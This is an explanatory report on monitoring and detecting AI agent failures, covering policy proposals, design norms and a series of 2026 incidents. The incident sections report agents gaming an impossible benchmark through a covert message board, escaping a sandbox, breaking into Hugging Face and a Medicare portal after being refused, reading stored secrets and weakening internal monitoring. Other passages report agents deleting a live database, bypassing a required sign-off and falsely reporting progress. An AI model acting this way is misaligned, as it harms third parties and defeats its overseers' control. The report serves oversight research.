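# Rules for detecting AI agent failures, and design norms for agents before wide deployment

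## AI agents, their failures and who can require monitoring

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps through software tools, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can send an email, edit a file or make a payment itself, so a mistake may do harm before anyone sees it. Regulators and AI companies have therefore begun to ask who should monitor agents while they work, and how developers should build agents so that they can be monitored. The answers so far come from a few laws, a good deal of non-binding guidance, voluntary technical standards, contracts and company policy.

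Definitions of an agent differ. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more directly it acts in the world towards long-term goals, and the less a person has to intervene or specify the method. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a clear cutoff to choose 30 prominent products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They included only products that work with minimal oversight, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls, can change things on a computer, and can handle vague instructions. A tool is any outside program or service that the model can call, such as a file system or a payment service. A lawmaker's choice of definition determines which systems a rule about agents covers.

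The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent (the EU AI Act calls it a provider), and the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use. An agent failure is an action, or series of actions, that departs from what the user or operator authorised or intended. The cause may be a model's error, a broken tool, or an attacker's instruction hidden in a web page.

### How a run goes wrong

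An agent works in a loop. The model makes a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. A failure can start at any of these points. The ordered record of the whole run, called a trace, often shows where it started.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 the agent issued a command to find the repository's folder and move into it. The command did not move it there, but it printed no error, so the agent assumed it had worked. Each later step followed sensibly from the one before, and the agent wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to add its work to the repository and got a message that there was no repository there.

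In the 1,184 failed runs of command-line tasks that Zhao and colleagues examined, signs of trouble often appeared well after the error that caused the failure. That error came at a median of step 7. Half the runs were past recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. Two people checked every label, so the order of events is fairly reliable. But the models date from 2025, and newer ones may fail less often or at different points.

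Long runs are fragile because every step adds a chance of failure. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and the agent never repairs a mistake, a run of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᵗ. An interview published by the IEEE Computer Society gives the example of a 10% error rate per step, which leaves a seven-step workflow with a 48% chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that the chance of success falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. An agent's chance of success therefore falls to 50% after about seven steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%.

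Neither assumption holds in practice. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as a task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected by their earlier mistakes. Agents can also recover from errors. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, 71% of successful runs included at least one recovery. The formula shows why longer tasks are riskier, but it cannot predict how often a particular agent will fail. When several agents work together, errors can also pass between them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agents that typically accept flawed input from another agent without the sanity check a human colleague might make.

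### Recording, detecting and intervening

People use "monitoring" for three tasks. Recording means producing the trace. Detecting means recognising a failure in the run. Intervening means blocking, pausing or undoing an action, or calling a person who can. An organisation can do any one of these badly while doing the others well.

Detecting a failure does not require storing a record of it. Chan and colleagues compare detection to a filter in a messaging service, which can delete a harmful message at once without keeping a log of the conversation. This matters to business customers who do not want a supplier to hold their data. Detection lag is the time between a failure and its discovery by the organisation responsible for the agent. If a company stores complete traces but reads none of them until a customer complains, its detection lag may still be weeks long.

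For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read 95 failed runs from public collections. In 68 of them, the trace held evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only 7. An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a problem in 29 runs. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none fully removed the fault. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the underlying mistaken belief. No human has yet checked the model's annotations, and the runs come from older test systems, so the exact shares should be read with caution.

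Zhao and colleagues tested detection more directly by building a monitor, a program or model that checks an agent's actions. It read only the first part of each run and had to judge whether the run was already past recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the failures, and its median advance warning was zero steps. It caught 28.8% when it was told what the task required, and 18.2% when it was given only the task's name. A monitor evidently needs a statement of what the agent was supposed to do, and the deployer is often the only party that has one.

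False alarms (alerts about acceptable actions) were rare in this test, occurring in 2% to 3% of checks on the early parts of successful runs. That still means someone has to look at 20 to 30 alerts per thousand such checks.

Intervention is difficult because restoring an agent to an earlier state may not undo its actions. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a repository. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 more turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have cleared its false belief but left the account with the wrong name. Wang and colleagues judged that such a restoration would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs.

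Laws and guidance often refer instead to human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person understand, approve, correct or stop what a system does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that meaningful oversight requires people to be able to monitor agents in real time and override them, and warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work for agents. Oversight also costs money and reduces the autonomy that made the deployer want an agent.

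### When a check takes place

The most direct treatment of the subject is *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent as it acts, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls a person. Because no single control catches everything, the paper proposes checks before an action, during it and across many steps. How strong these checks should be depends on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and what the agent's design allows it to do.

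A check before the action might have compared the account renaming with the agent's task and blocked the change. A check during an action suits operations that take time, such as a bulk deletion that a monitor can halt after the first few files. Only a check across steps would have caught the waiting, because the report that a colleague had not replied was unusual only in that it appeared 81 times. Some failures show up only across several agents. Chan and colleagues give the example of price collusion, where each agent's behaviour looks harmless until a monitor compares it with the other agents' behaviour.

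Checks also differ in whether they hold the action back. A blocking check works like a bank's fraud control, which suspends a suspicious payment until the customer confirms it. A later review examines the trace after the agent has acted. Blocking can prevent harm altogether, but it slows the agent, and every false alarm stops legitimate work. A later reviewer can see how the run turned out but can't stop a payment that has already left the account. Later review helps if someone can still undo the action or if the same failure is likely to recur.

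Products on the market at the end of 2025 mixed these approaches. Staufer and colleagues found that some coding agents asked for confirmation before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Two of the five browser agents gave the user no way to step in once a task had begun.

### Architectural norms

An architectural norm is a shared expectation about how developers build agents, including what the agents record, how they identify themselves and how people can stop them. The Partnership on AI called for public discussion of such norms before companies deploy agents widely.

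The first is a common trace format. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that every trace should show which model the agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, so that monitoring works the same way across the industry. Of the 30 products in the index, only 10 gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions, and 12 offered no monitoring of usage or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

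Agent identity norms concern who or what is acting. An identifier can show only that an agent is involved, or it can identify the particular agent and the people answerable for it. Seven products published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Within an organisation, *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) advises against running an agent through a shared account or permanently under an employee's name, because even a complete trace may then not show whether a person or an agent acted.

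Limits on permissions follow an old principle of computer security, least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. The agent looking for Alex Turner had administrator rights, although it only needed to ask a question. Its case bears on a dispute over whether developers should constrain agents by design and worry less about monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen object that constraints assume people can predict failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures they cannot predict. They are right about monitoring, but a limit on permissions can work without much foresight. For example, a developer could have withheld the right to rename accounts without predicting that an agent would rename itself.

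Finally, 20 of the 30 products documented a way to stop the agent. Four documented none, although they act autonomously, and some business platforms let a customer stop all its agents at once but not individually. Stopping an agent becomes harder if it has started others to help it, and Chan and colleagues observe that there is no established method for detecting when this has happened.

All four norms have counterparts in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its ten principles for agents include auditability, traceable identity, least privilege and interruptibility. Experts agree fairly widely on the features a well-built agent should have, but the index suggests that many products lack them. Staufer and colleagues recorded what companies had made public and did not test the products, so some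 controls may exist without public documentation.

### Who can make monitoring compulsory

Several kinds of body can turn such expectations into requirements, with very different force.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute or regulation | Legislatures, and agencies acting under their authority | Binding, with sanctions such as fines or orders |
| Supervisory guidance | Sector regulators, for example in banking | Not binding in itself, but it tells firms how a supervisor is likely to read their binding duties |
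| Technical standard | Standards bodies | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Contract | Buyers and suppliers | Binding on the parties, who can claim damages or end the contract |
| Product design and company policy | Developers | The developer can usually change it, but it settles what deployers are able to do |

Documents on AI governance tend to list laws and voluntary guidance side by side. *The Integrator Advantage*, which advises small and medium-sized companies, cites the EU AI Act, a risk profile from the US standards agency NIST, and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 as "useful anchors". Only the Act is a law, but companies may still have to follow the other two, for instance if a large customer refuses to buy from suppliers that don't.

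Private firms can sometimes move faster than legislatures. Chan and colleagues note that the provider of a tool, such as a payment service, could reject any agent that does not identify itself. Developers would then have to comply if they wanted their agents to use the service, whatever the law in their country. This route has gaps because when users run a downloadable model on their own hardware, there is no deployer to attach an identifier or monitor the run. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to support identifier standards early and work with developers to understand how agents behave.

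Rule-makers have to decide whom a monitoring rule binds, and control over an agent is usually divided. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses set up their own agents using OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee everything its customers will use the agents for, and those customers cannot inspect the model. A rule that binds only the deployer may therefore require records that the deployer's software does not produce. The Partnership on AI has found that today's agent frameworks, the software used to build agents, do not consistently generate the records that businesses need for monitoring.

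Five questions make it possible to compare rules as different as a trading regulation and a voluntary standard:

1. **Who must monitor?** The duty may fall on the developer, the deployer or both.
2. **What must they detect?** A rule may cover any malfunction, or only breaches of permission or serious harm.
3. **How fast?** A duty to keep logs sets no limit on the detection lag, while a duty to monitor in real time may still leave open how soon anyone must act on an alert.
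4. **Whom must they tell?** It could be the user, a regulator, or other people whom the failure affects.
5. **What follows if they do not comply?** The consequence may be a fine, the loss of a licence or a contract, or a supervisor's criticism, and for many voluntary norms there is none.

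## The Partnership on AI proposal of 2025

The Partnership on AI published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* on 11 September 2025. Its thirteen authors included employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, researchers from universities and the Alan Turing Institute, and analysts from policy organisations such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. None came from a regulator or from a business that mainly buys its agents, such as a bank or hospital. Such businesses would have to run much of the monitoring the paper recommends.

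*Agents of Change*, a Partnership on AI blog post about its plans, describes the paper as the foundation of a wider programme on monitoring. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which employs one of the paper's authors, gave the programme seed funding.

According to a summary in the newsletter RWATimes, the Partnership on AI paper calls for monitoring agents while they work, partly because current pre-release tests cover limited contexts and miss much of the many-step behaviour that agents show in use. The paper proposes automating this monitoring because people struggle to keep up with an agent's speed.

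### Which agents the paper covers

The paper ranks agents by their influence on the digital environment and covers only levels 3 to 5. At these levels an agent acts autonomously over several steps, so it can add new errors to those it inherits from the underlying model. A model that misreads a date of birth in a chat produces one wrong answer, but an agent may search a database with the wrong date, open the wrong person's record and base its next steps on it.

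*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also uses a five-level scale, but defines the levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The two scales overlap, but an agent can rank high on one and low on the other. An agent that tidies a private folder overnight has a great deal of autonomy but little influence. An agent that prepares large payments for an employee to approve has less autonomy, but its mistakes could cost far more.

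In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents, and found every kind at both low and high autonomy. An autonomy cutoff therefore doesn't separate agents that fail in these ways from agents that don't. But autonomy did affect how far a failure reached and whether anyone could undo it, and the high-autonomy cases included harm to people who had never used the agent. This gives some support to a cutoff based on consequences, although press reports can't show how often each kind of failure happens.

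### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

Within levels 3 to 5, three factors determine how strong the detection should be. One is the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. The Partnership on AI gives examples of each factor.

| Factor | Calls for stronger detection | Calls for less |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: how serious a failure could be | Access to sensitive personal or financial data; messages that can create legal liability; work in a regulated high-risk field; changes to critical code | Writing a CV or website text; scheduling; summarising |
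| Reversibility: how easily someone can correct a failure | Making payments; deleting or overwriting data; sending messages | Work in a test environment; actions through outside services that allow some reversal |
| Affordances: what the design enables | Free choice and combination of tools; memory that lasts between sessions; extended planning | Predefined tools and workflows; memory of a single episode only |

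Affordances describe the agent, while stakes and reversibility mostly describe the action it takes. Affordances matter because a more flexible agent can fail in ways that are harder to notice. For example, if an agent keeps memory between sessions, false information it stored during one task can affect a different task days later.

The same job can also be low-risk by one factor and high-risk by another. Scheduling is on the low-stakes list, but an agent that schedules a meeting usually sends invitations, and sending messages is on the irreversible list. A deployer therefore has to consider all three factors together.

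The paper's layers of detection (before an action, during it and across many steps) apply to failures in planning, tool choice and execution. A bank's agent might plan to skip a required step, pick the wrong database, or search the right database under the wrong name. A monitor can catch the bad plan before the agent calls any tool. It can catch the wrong name only if it has data on which applicant the agent should be dealing with.

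### A bank's onboarding agent

Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank that deploys agents to take on new clients. Srikumar is also the first author of the 2025 paper. If the bank's agent checks identity documents, pulls credit histories and writes to applicants, the paper's categories could apply to these actions as follows.

| Action | Stakes | Reversibility | Affordances | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
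| Checking identity | High: sensitive personal data | Mostly reversible, because the bank can repeat the check | Constrained, if the agent uses one approved service | During the action: halt if the agent opens another person's file |
| Pulling a credit history | High: sensitive financial data | Partly reversible, if the credit agency can cancel a mistaken search | Constrained, if the agent uses one agency and a fixed form | Before the action: confirm the applicant's identity and consent |
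| Writing to an applicant | High for a refusal, low for a reminder | Irreversible | Unconstrained, if the agent composes freely | Before the action: hold refusals for an employee and let reminders go |

Automating identity checks carries risks, even though reading a passport changes nothing and the bank can correct a wrongful rejection by checking again. A wrongful acceptance is worse because every later step relies on it. The reversible grade also covers only the check itself, so it doesn't apply if the agent uploads the passport to the wrong service, where nobody can reliably get it back.

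The credit search relies on an outside company, and the Partnership's table lists actions through third-party services "with conditional reversibility" as reversible, so the search's grade depends on the agency's terms. A bank that doesn't know those terms would be wise to treat the search as irreversible and check before it happens.

The grade applies to the action, not the tool, because an agent can use the same tool for actions with different consequences. For example, the agent uses one email account to remind one applicant about a missing document and to send a refusal to another. Neither letter can be unsent, but only the refusal is likely to create legal liability. The monitor has to read the draft to distinguish them, and the bank has to specify which kinds of letter an employee must see.

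These checks would still miss some failures. For example, if two applicants are called Maria Silva, the agent might open the wrong file at the first step and do everything else properly. The consent would be valid, the credit search would succeed and the letter would be polite, but it would refuse one woman an account because of the other's debts. To catch this, a monitor has to track the application number through the whole run and detect that it changed.

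Other problems would appear only across many runs. The agent might ask applicants from one district for extra documents more often than other applicants, although each request looks reasonable by itself. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a human reviewer would then have to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. That takes knowledge of lending and the law, which someone hired to sort alerts may not have.

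### Choices the framework leaves open

The framework sets no thresholds, so a bank can grade every action and still not know whether one that is high-stakes but easy to reverse needs a blocking check or a later review.

The bank also has to choose whether to grade the risk of a whole deployment or of each action. Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to match their monitoring to the risk of each deployment, and contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on a loan application. If the bank grades the whole deployment, its onboarding agent is high-risk and even a reminder letter gets heavy monitoring. Grading each action costs less to run but takes more work to set up, and the bank may get some of the grades wrong.

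People who grade reversibility disagree, even though it looks like the most factual of the three factors. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorted tools into five classes by whether someone could undo a mistake. Its classes differed from the tools' existing labels for 118 of 481 tools. One reviewer, working with an AI system, approved 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched the paper's.

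Part of the difficulty is that recovery depends on the system in which the agent acts. In experiments with files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery varied with what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since. The Partnership lists overwriting data as irreversible, but if the bank's database keeps every old address, an employee can restore the one the agent overwrote. The bank can therefore change the action's grade by improving its backups.

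Finer grades can be worth the added complexity. Waghmare and Sufi could attribute an attack to a particular action in 29 recorded runs. A guard based on the five classes stopped that action for approval in all 29, while a simpler rule that separated reading from writing did so in 18. The guard added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. The evidence is still preliminary, since Waghmare and Sufi designed both the classes and the test.

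Then the bank has to decide how readily the monitor should raise an alarm. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports a test of monitors that need very little compute on 2,823 agent runs. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they caught 71% of failures. If the bank handled 2,000 applications a day and the agent failed on 1% of them, a monitor that performed as it did in the test would catch about 14 of the 20 failures and raise 99 false alarms, about seven for every failure it caught.

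Whether that many false alarms are acceptable depends on who reads the alerts and how serious a missed failure would be. A bank might accept seven false alarms to stop one wrongful refusal, but not to correct a typing error in a reminder. The test can't answer this for a bank, because most of the models tested were small and a bank's failures may look different.

Sending everything to a person for approval doesn't avoid the choice either. Wang and colleagues found incidents that an approval checkpoint would have missed, and they cite earlier research in which people checking automated recommendations came to accept them with little scrutiny. An employee who has approved 300 sound letters in a morning may well approve the next without reading it.

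The Partnership's paper acknowledges part of this problem, warning that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm people or miss critical failures, and that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. The RWATimes summary also lists a request for standard tests of how many failures a monitor catches, how often it interrupts people unnecessarily, and how quickly it responds. Such tests would let a bank compare two monitors, but the bank would still have to decide how many missed failures it can tolerate.

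### The comparison with car safety

Carmakers have a more developed way of deciding how much protection a function needs. The standard ISO 26262 grades a hazard by severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous) and controllability (how well the driver or others could avoid the harm). These grades determine whether the hazard gets a safety level from A to D or needs only ordinary quality management. A steering failure on a motorway rates high for severity and exposure and low for controllability, so the steering has to meet strict requirements.

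According to the RWATimes summary, the Partnership's paper presents this method, together with layered controls, as a model for agents. Severity corresponds closely to stakes. Controllability resembles reversibility, but it concerns whether someone can prevent harm while the failure unfolds, whereas reversibility concerns whether they can repair it afterwards. A driver may be able to steer out of a skid before it becomes a crash that nobody can undo. The bank's credit search could be too quick for anyone to stop but possible to cancel the next day.

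The Partnership's three factors include no direct counterpart to exposure, which seems to be a gap for agents. A misleading sentence in one reminder letter is a minor problem, but if the agent sends that letter to every applicant for a month, the bank may mislead tens of thousands of people, even though the stakes of each letter stay the same. A deployer could address this by counting how often the agent takes an action and grading their combined stakes.

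Backup systems in cars also depend on detection, because they can take over only after something detects that the main system has failed. The bank's backup might be a team of employees who process applications by hand. They can't step in until a monitor halts the agent and passes them the case.

But a language model is less predictable than a brake. UL Solutions' *Safe and Secure Autonomy* explains that ISO 26262 assumes predictable behaviour that engineers can verify with traditional tests, while an AI system may give different outputs for the same input. ISO 26262 also concerns hazards from hardware or software faults. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, because a function is inadequate or someone misuses it in a foreseeable way.

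Many agent failures are of this second kind. When the bank's agent opens the wrong Maria Silva's file, the database, the email account and the model may all be working as built. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that such a hazard can occur even in a car component for which ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management. If that carries over to agents, a bank that grades reminder letters as low-risk should still read a sample of them.

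### Constraint against monitoring

Developers can constrain an agent by running it in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to live systems. Srikumar and Nguyen claim that constraints alone are not enough, because people can't predict every failure. Wang and colleagues describe two incidents from 2025 that help to test this claim.

In July of that year, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database. The agent still had access to delete the data despite a freeze on changes, and the founder found out only afterwards. As with the renamed chat account, a technical limit would have prevented the failure even if no one had foreseen its exact form. A monitor would have helped only if it had blocked the command.

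The other case involved Kiro, an Amazon agent assigned to fix a bug. Amazon required two people to sign off on changes to live systems, but the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Tighter permissions might have prevented this, but the case supports Srikumar and Nguyen's view that a deployer can't count on having blocked every way around a constraint in advance.

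Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* gives a more general reason that constraints fall short. Permissions apply to single operations, such as running a command or opening a system, while the harm comes from their combined outcome. The bank's agent needs permission to read credit files and write letters. With both, it could mention one applicant's debts in a letter to another. The bank could prevent this by giving the agent access to only one applicant's file at a time. No such limit would stop it from asking applicants in one district for more documents, because each request is an operation the bank wants to allow.

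Monitoring requires some foresight too, because a monitor like the one Zhao and colleagues built works better when someone has specified what the task requires. The lightweight monitors in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* are closer to what Srikumar and Nguyen have in mind. They were trained only on healthy runs and raised an alarm when a new run looked different, so nobody had to list the possible failures first. Someone still had to decide which runs were healthy. If the bank's past runs treated one district unfairly, a monitor trained on them would treat that as normal.

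The 2025 framework already allows both approaches, because constraints reduce an agent's affordances. If the bank makes its agent choose from ten approved letters, the agent needs less monitoring than one that writes freely. But it is also less flexible, so an applicant with an unusual question may get an unsuitable answer or have to wait for an employee. Constraints and monitoring can therefore partly replace each other, and a deployer can choose the less burdensome mix for each action.

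Companies that advised the US standards agency NIST in early 2026 mostly wanted both. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most recommended combination was least privilege, isolation and controls while the agent runs. Some of these companies, such as Palo Alto Networks and Splunk, sell security or monitoring products, so they have a commercial interest in their advice. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for separate virtual machines over containers, a lighter form of isolation in which programs share the core of the host's operating system. Strong isolation suits a coding agent that can work on a copy of the code, but the bank's agent has to reach the credit agency and the applicants to do its job.

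### Requests to policymakers

The paper is not binding. The RWATimes summary lists the paper's requests to governments and regulators on human oversight, liability, incident reporting, disclosure and testing.

Regulators should explain how much of an agent's activity a person must be able to observe, and what part automated detection may play in oversight. Such guidance could apply, for example, to the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Our bank would want to know whether a monitor that holds refusals for an employee counts as human oversight, or whether an employee has to follow the whole application.

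The proposal calls for explicit liability rules, so that developers and deployers have a financial reason to install good detection. The think tank interface goes further, proposing that liability move from the user towards the developer as an agent's autonomy rises. It cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy.

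The analogy is imperfect because a carmaker largely fixes what its car can do, whereas Wang and colleagues found that much of what an agent does depends on how an organisation sets it up, including how much it completes before a person is involved again. If the bank switches off the approval step for refusals, it seems odd to hold only the developer responsible for the resulting letters. A workable rule would probably have to account for who chose the setting.

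Incident reporting has a longer history in other fields. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports of accidents and near-misses to find their causes. One aviation scheme classifies causes at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and the organisation's own decisions. In the Maria Silva case, the unsafe act was opening the wrong file, and one condition that led to it was that the bank's system allowed searches by name alone. An investigator might also find poor supervision, because nobody was reading the monitor's alerts, and trace it to the managers' decision to cut the team that did.

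Such an inquiry needs details that public reports of AI incidents often lack. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare agents by approval requirements, scope of action and other features, but the reports rarely recorded these consistently, so the researchers had to use two broad bands of autonomy instead. If regulators create a reporting scheme, they should ask what the agent was allowed to do and when a person could have stopped it.

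Under disclosure, developers would publish how they tested their failure detection and why they chose it, for example in the system cards that accompany new models. The proposal also calls for public funding for testbeds, where researchers can try out detection in narrow, high-stakes fields before companies rely on it. In a testbed for onboarding, researchers could invent applicants with identical names and measure how often a monitor notices that an agent has confused them. Governments could add to the incentives by favouring well-monitored agents when they buy, and insurers could favour them in their terms.

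An early public discussion of architectural norms is practical because what an agent records and how it stops are easier to change before thousands of businesses have built their operations around the agent. The Partnership has continued the work with a new steering committee on AI safety and a later report on the records that agent software fails to produce. Meanwhile, deployment has continued. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking direct action, such as editing files or making transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

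## Agent incidents of 2026 and how long they went unnoticed

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems or weakened the companies' own internal controls. Most of these agents were in training or in tests, often with fewer safeguards than customers' agents have. Five of the nine cases below have enough known dates to estimate how long the incident went unnoticed, and the estimates range from less than a day to almost eight weeks.

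| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When others learned of it | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: an internal agent exposed data for two hours | March | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Public: 30 July | Unknown |
| Google: a model entered three companies' systems during a test | May | Unknown | Unknown | Public: September | Unknown |
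| OpenAI: break-in at an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | Government: 10 September; public: 24 September | Up to 55 days |
| OpenAI: agents took control of an internal server | 26 June | OpenAI, after an alert on 27 June | 5 July | Public: August | 9 days |
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | Public: 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 9 days from the first break-in |
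| OpenAI: about 18,000 posts on a German-language wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Weeks before 4 September | Public: early September | Unknown |
| OpenAI: break-in at a New South Wales government site | Around the start of October | OpenAI, after an alarm | Within 48 hours | State government: within 48 hours | Up to 2 days |
| OpenAI: agents weakened internal monitoring | 3 and 6 October | OpenAI | The same day | Public: 20 October | Less than a day |

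Little is known about how long the cases outside OpenAI went unnoticed. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's three break-ins happened during misconfigured tests going back to April. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian-language news article from bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini model entered the three companies' systems during a security test in May and that Google confirmed the case in September. The public heard of both cases months after they happened, but this doesn't show how long the failures went undetected, because a company may know about a failure long before announcing it.

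### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit security weaknesses. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another.

Some of the tasks were apparently impossible. OpenAI reports in its technical account of the incident that the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board, where they looked together for ways to cheat. The agents had set up the board on an internal server meant for software packages.

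*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

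OpenAI's staff and security tools had noticed parts of this behaviour well before the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the server to communicate |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
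| 5 July | The server had failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed security tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the test that day and linked it to Hugging Face the next |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. Between 11 and 13 July, they reached private data and code by using login details that other people had left exposed and by exploiting weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems.

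Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026), but it did not know whose agents were responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents only by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. A norm that agents identify themselves might have saved some of this work, but agents that have escaped their developer's network controls may also evade a system that labels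 their traffic with an identifier.

The nine-day lag in the table runs from the first break-in on 11 July to 20 July. It would be almost eight weeks if counted from 26 May, when staff first saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The monitoring worked on 27 June, when a tool raised an alert and people traced it to the right test, but they then wrongly let the test continue.

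Agents can also do damage after an alert if responders are slow to stop them. On 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, the first alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created an administrator account for themselves.

### The Medicare portal

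The Australian case did less damage but went unnoticed for much longer. The government agency Services Australia ran a web portal that published statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November.

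During an internal test, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from another government body, it broke into the Medicare portal early on 19 June in Australia (18 June UTC). It accessed material including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had clearly told the agent "no" and that it had found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A monitor following the run could have flagged the agent because it kept trying to get data after the portal had denied it access, without knowing anything about the weakness it eventually used.

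OpenAI found the case while searching old runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. Services Australia had not noticed the break-in. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it might never have been discovered without the company's message, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

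OpenAI took another 29 days to send that message. Kwon said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia kept for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the following afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office heard about it on 19 September, and Albanese told the public on 24 September.

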